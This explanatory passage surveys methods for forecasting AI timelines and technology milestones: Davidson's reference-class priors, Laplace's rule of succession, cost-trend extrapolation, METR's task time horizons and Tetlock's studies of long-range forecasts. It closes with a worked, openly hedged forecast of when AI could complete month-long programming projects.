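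- If AGI is like other hard problems in computer science, and researchers solve a quarter of those within 20 years, its chance in the first year of work is about 1 in 60.
- If it is like the inventions that automated a wide range of work, and these come less than once a century, its chance is below 1 in 100.
- If it is like the ambitious goals of other scientific fields, and more than 5% of those succeed within 50 years, its chance is above 1 in 1,000.

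In Davidson's model, a first-year chance of 1 in 60 gives a median wait of about 60 years, and 1 in 1,000 gives about 1,000 years. The choice of reference class therefore matters far more than any adjustment for overruns. For ambitious technologies, he lists 11 real examples with a median completion time of 75 years. Because the list includes only completed efforts, it probably understates the typical wait.

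### Extending a trend

If a technology has been getting steadily cheaper or better, a forecaster can assume the trend will continue at the same rate. Farmer and Lafond's simplest method uses only past costs. It takes the average yearly change over the last m years and extends it h years into the future. They work with logarithms, so a fall from $100 to $50 counts the same as one from $10 to $5.

They also derived a formula for how wrong such forecasts should be:

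typical error ≈ s × √(h + h²/m)

Here s is the noise, meaning how much the yearly changes usually differ from their average. The first h accounts for random shocks, which add up over time. If a shortage pushes up the price this year, next year's change starts from the higher price. The h²/m accounts for the forecaster having only m years of data, which leaves her estimate of the trend slightly off and adds to the forecast's error every year. With 20 years of data, the typical error is 2.5s for a forecast five years ahead and 6.3s for one 20 years ahead.

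Applying the formula to three of their technologies, with 20 years of data and a forecast 20 years ahead, gives:

| Technology | Yearly fall in cost | s | Typical error in the cost | Same error in years of progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Milk | 2% | 0.02 | a factor of 1.1 | about 6 |
| Solar panels | 10% | 0.15 | a factor of 2.6 | about 9 |
| Computer memory chips | 36% | 0.38 | a factor of 11 | about 5 |

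Even if a forecast of memory prices is wrong by a factor of 11, the trend behind it may still be a good guide to when memory will reach a given price. Memory gets cheaper so quickly that a factor of 11 is only about five years of progress.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on the cost records of 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. For each point in the past, they used only the six most recent years of costs to forecast the years that followed. This gave them 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Good years for costs tend to follow one another, so cost changes cancel out less than independent changes would. Multiplying the formula's result by about 1.4 corrects for the larger errors and gives a typical error of 3.5s at five years and 8.9s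 at 20.

Farmer and Lafond's test also gives some evidence on whether people who extend trends underestimate the distance. For forecasts up to 11 years ahead, they found no reliable bias in either direction. Over longer periods, progress was slightly slower than forecast, but fewer technologies had records long enough to include.

Real forecasters would probably have done worse. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. Someone forecasting halfway through those records couldn't have known which ones to drop.

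Even a steady trend gives a wide range of dates. Suppose someone in 2013 wanted to know when solar panels would cost a third as much. Costs had fallen by about 10% a year for 33 years, which points to 2024. With the larger errors that Farmer and Lafond found, the chance that panels would be that cheap was about 10% by 2018, 50% by 2024 and 90% by about 2045. Solar power systems got 15% cheaper each year in the 2010s. At that rate, costs fall by two thirds in about seven years, which is early but well within the range.

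This method works only if the forecaster knows what level the milestone requires. She can extrapolate the price of solar panels to any year, but she needs a separate argument for the price at which most households will buy them.

### What do years of failure imply?

Some milestones have no trend to extend, and all anyone knows is that people have tried for a long time without success. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for such cases. After n failures and no successes, the chance of success at the next attempt is 1 ÷ (n + 2), and the chance of at least one success in the next k attempts is

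k ÷ (n + k + 1)

Researchers have been trying to build human-level AI since the Dartmouth conference of 1956. If each year counts as one attempt, and none had succeeded by 2026, the chance of success in the next 20 years is 20 ÷ (70 + 20 + 1), or about 22%.

Davidson points out that this result depends on an absurd starting assumption. Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of success at the first attempt, so someone using it in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. The length chosen for an attempt also affects the result, though it shouldn't. If an attempt lasts a month instead of a year, the chance of AGI in the first ten years rises to 99%.

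He therefore lets the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year, and then lowers it with each failure. If that chance is 1 in N, the formula becomes

k ÷ (N + n + k − 1)

| Chance in the first year | Chance within the first 10 years | Chance in the next 20 years, after 70 failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 91% | 22% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 11% |
| 1 in 300 | 3% | 5% |
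| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 2% |

Davidson prefers a starting estimate of 1 in 300 for the yearly chance of success, with a plausible range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. By his formula, 70 years of failure should lower that estimate only to 1 in 370. AI researchers' long record of failure is therefore a weak argument against their succeeding soon, unless one expected them to succeed quickly from the start.

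Far more people work on AI now than in 1956, so a year of work today should count for more. Davidson also counted each 1% increase in the total research done so far as one attempt. A decade in which that total doubles contains about 70 attempts, while a decade in which it grows by a tenth contains about ten. He did the same with the computing power used to develop AI. For the period from 2021 to 2036, his central estimate was 4% when he counted years, 8% when he counted researchers' work and 15% when he counted computing power.

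He combined these, allowed a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and put the probability of AGI at about 8% by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and about 20% by 2100. The same calculation with Laplace's rule gave 20% by 2036.

A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of Davidson's model, called the approach "useless" because nobody can say what the first attempt at AGI was or how likely it was to succeed. Davidson partly avoids this problem by choosing the chance of success over a longer period, such as 20 years, so it doesn't matter whether an attempt lasts a month or a year. But choosing that chance still takes judgement.

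The method also leaves out nearly everything people know about AI. In 2021, it would have produced the same estimate whether the best programs could write essays or only play chess. Davidson acknowledges this and treats the result as a starting point for a forecaster to adjust. The adjustment can be large, since AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 estimated a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2042.

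### Measuring progress along the way

One way to account for progress is to choose a measure that should keep rising until the milestone arrives. For example, METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a system can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the tasks take skilled humans. This length is called the task time horizon.

METR tests AI systems on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For most of the tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do them and records how long they take. It then has an AI system try each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the time a person needs. The system's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve falls to 50%. A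 two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works, and AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. Suppose a forecaster wants to know when the horizon will reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. The number of doublings needed is

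log₂(167 ÷ 16) ≈ 3.4

If the horizon doubles every four months, this takes about 14 months, and if it doubles every seven months, about 24.

METR originally estimated that AI time horizons double every seven months. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post about METR's revised figures for 2026, puts the recent pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The post predicts that progress will slow again in 2026 or 2027, because companies have been devoting a growing share of their computing power to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and that share can't keep growing forever.

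METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, probably because too few of them are long enough to make the system fail. METR estimates the task length at which a system fails half the time. If the system completes most of the longest tasks, that length lies beyond the data, and one or two results can change the estimate a lot. Even if the true horizon was 32 hours instead of 16, the system was only one doubling ahead, which moves the estimated date for the 167-hour mark four to seven months earlier.

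Reaching 167 hours wouldn't mean that AI could replace someone for a month. The people METR times are new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day of a job, and someone who already knows the project might finish much sooner. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. METR found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks, and that their scores fell substantially when people judged the work as a whole rather than by automatic tests.

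The horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR expects it to vary by several factors of ten across all paid tasks, although METR has found similar growth in other fields. If AI's horizon in some field is a hundred times shorter than in programming and doubles at the same pace, AI will reach any given horizon in that field 27 to 47 months later than in programming.

A system's chance of success can vary widely among tasks of the same length, including those at its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two and a quarter hours. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% figure would be very misleading for someone whose work resembles the tasks it never completed.

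### Can long-range forecasts get better?

There is little direct evidence that any method makes forecasts over decades more accurate. Muehlhauser looked for some in 2019 and found several obstacles besides vague wording. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, so someone who was right half the time could have been realistic or badly overconfident. Researchers had seldom checked how hard the questions were by comparing the forecasts with a simple rule, such as extending the latest trend. Many forecasters also had little reason to be careful, since nobody seems to have planned to check their answers. Muehlhauser commissioned a new study, but found it hard to learn much from that too. A proper experiment would test several methods on many forecasts, and each result would take at least ten years.

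In 1988 and 1997 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and other well-educated people which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked which borders would change. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) compares the answers with what had happened by 2022.

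They used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

| Subject | Specialists | Others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Changes to borders | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Specialists in nuclear weapons were clearly better than other forecasters at predicting new nuclear powers. When they gave an event a chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage. Accuracy fell on both subjects as forecasts looked further ahead, but about two and a half times as fast for borders.

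Tetlock and colleagues also found that people expected too many new nuclear powers and, on average, too few border changes, though the error about border changes was statistically clear only for the five-year forecasts. This is more evidence that the direction of the error depends on the subject.

The study suggests two easy improvements. A simple average of many people's forecasts was more accurate than most individual forecasters, and averaging helped most at 25 years. Forecasters can also check that their probabilities for different periods are consistent. If a country has a 20% chance of testing a bomb in the next five years, and the chance stays the same in each later five-year period, it has a 36% chance over ten years and a 67% chance over 25. Most people who gave at least 10% for five years raised their estimates too little for longer periods.

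These results come from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997, who spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues say they deliberately asked easy questions about things that change slowly, and that the period was calm. Nobody had to predict when a new technology would be invented, since nuclear weapons were already more than forty years old.

One reader of Muehlhauser's review objected to asking whether long-range forecasting works in general, because the answer depends on what is being forecast. Tetlock's results support this, since the same people forecasting at the same time did much better on one subject than on another.

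Discussion between experts may help less than hoped. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters had four months to discuss threats to humanity and incentives to share their best arguments. Neither group changed the other's views much. It may work better for both sides to agree in advance on what evidence they would accept, and then wait for it.

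### A worked forecast

Suppose someone in October 2026 wants to predict when AI will be able to do a programming project that takes a person a month. The forecast below is an illustration, and several of its numbers are guesses that readers could replace with their own.

1. Define the milestone so that a stranger could check it. Here, a single AI system has to complete at least half of 50 projects that each take a skilled newcomer about 167 hours, and the people who ordered the work have to accept it.

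2. Say what the dates mean and what they depend on. This forecast gives the dates by which the chance is 10%, 50% and 90%, assuming that no government or company halts development for more than a few months.

3. Start from measured progress. The best horizon METR had published by May 2026 was at least 16 hours, which leaves about 3.4 doublings.

4. Allow for what the measure leaves out. Real projects are messier than METR's tasks. If AI's horizon on real projects is a quarter as long, it needs two more doublings, and if it is a sixteenth as long, it needs four more.

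5. Combine these with different speeds, counting from spring 2026.

| Chance of arrival by then | Doublings needed | Time per doubling | Wait | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 3.4 | 4 months | 14 months | mid-2027 |
| 50% | 5.4 | 5.5 months | 30 months | autumn 2028 |
| 90% | 7.4 | 12 months | 89 months | autumn 2033 |

6. Compare the result with similar forecasts. Forecasters overestimated the wait for AI's mathematics gold medal, but underestimated the wait for self-driving cars and for the first year of progress in *AI 2027*. These cases disagree about the direction of the error, so they are a reason to keep the range wide and leave the middle date alone.

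7. Check that the probabilities agree. On this forecast, if the milestone hasn't arrived by autumn 2028, it has about a 28% chance of arriving in each of the next five years. A forecaster who finds that too high should move the last date later.

8. Decide in advance what would change the forecast. At 5.5 months per doubling, the best system of December 2026 should have a horizon of about 44 hours on METR's kind of task, though measuring it will require a set of longer tasks.

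| Observation | Change to the forecast |
| --- | --- |
| The best horizon in December 2026 is about 64 hours | Earlier, because it is doubling every four months |
| The best horizon in December 2026 is about 35 hours | Later, because it is doubling every seven months |
| Customers accept most week-long projects without repairs | Earlier, because real projects need few extra doublings |
| Customers reject most long projects that pass automatic tests | Later, because real projects need more extra doublings |

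For example, if the December reading is 35 hours and nothing else changes, 5.4 doublings will take about 38 months instead of 30, and the middle date will move from autumn 2028 to summer 2029.
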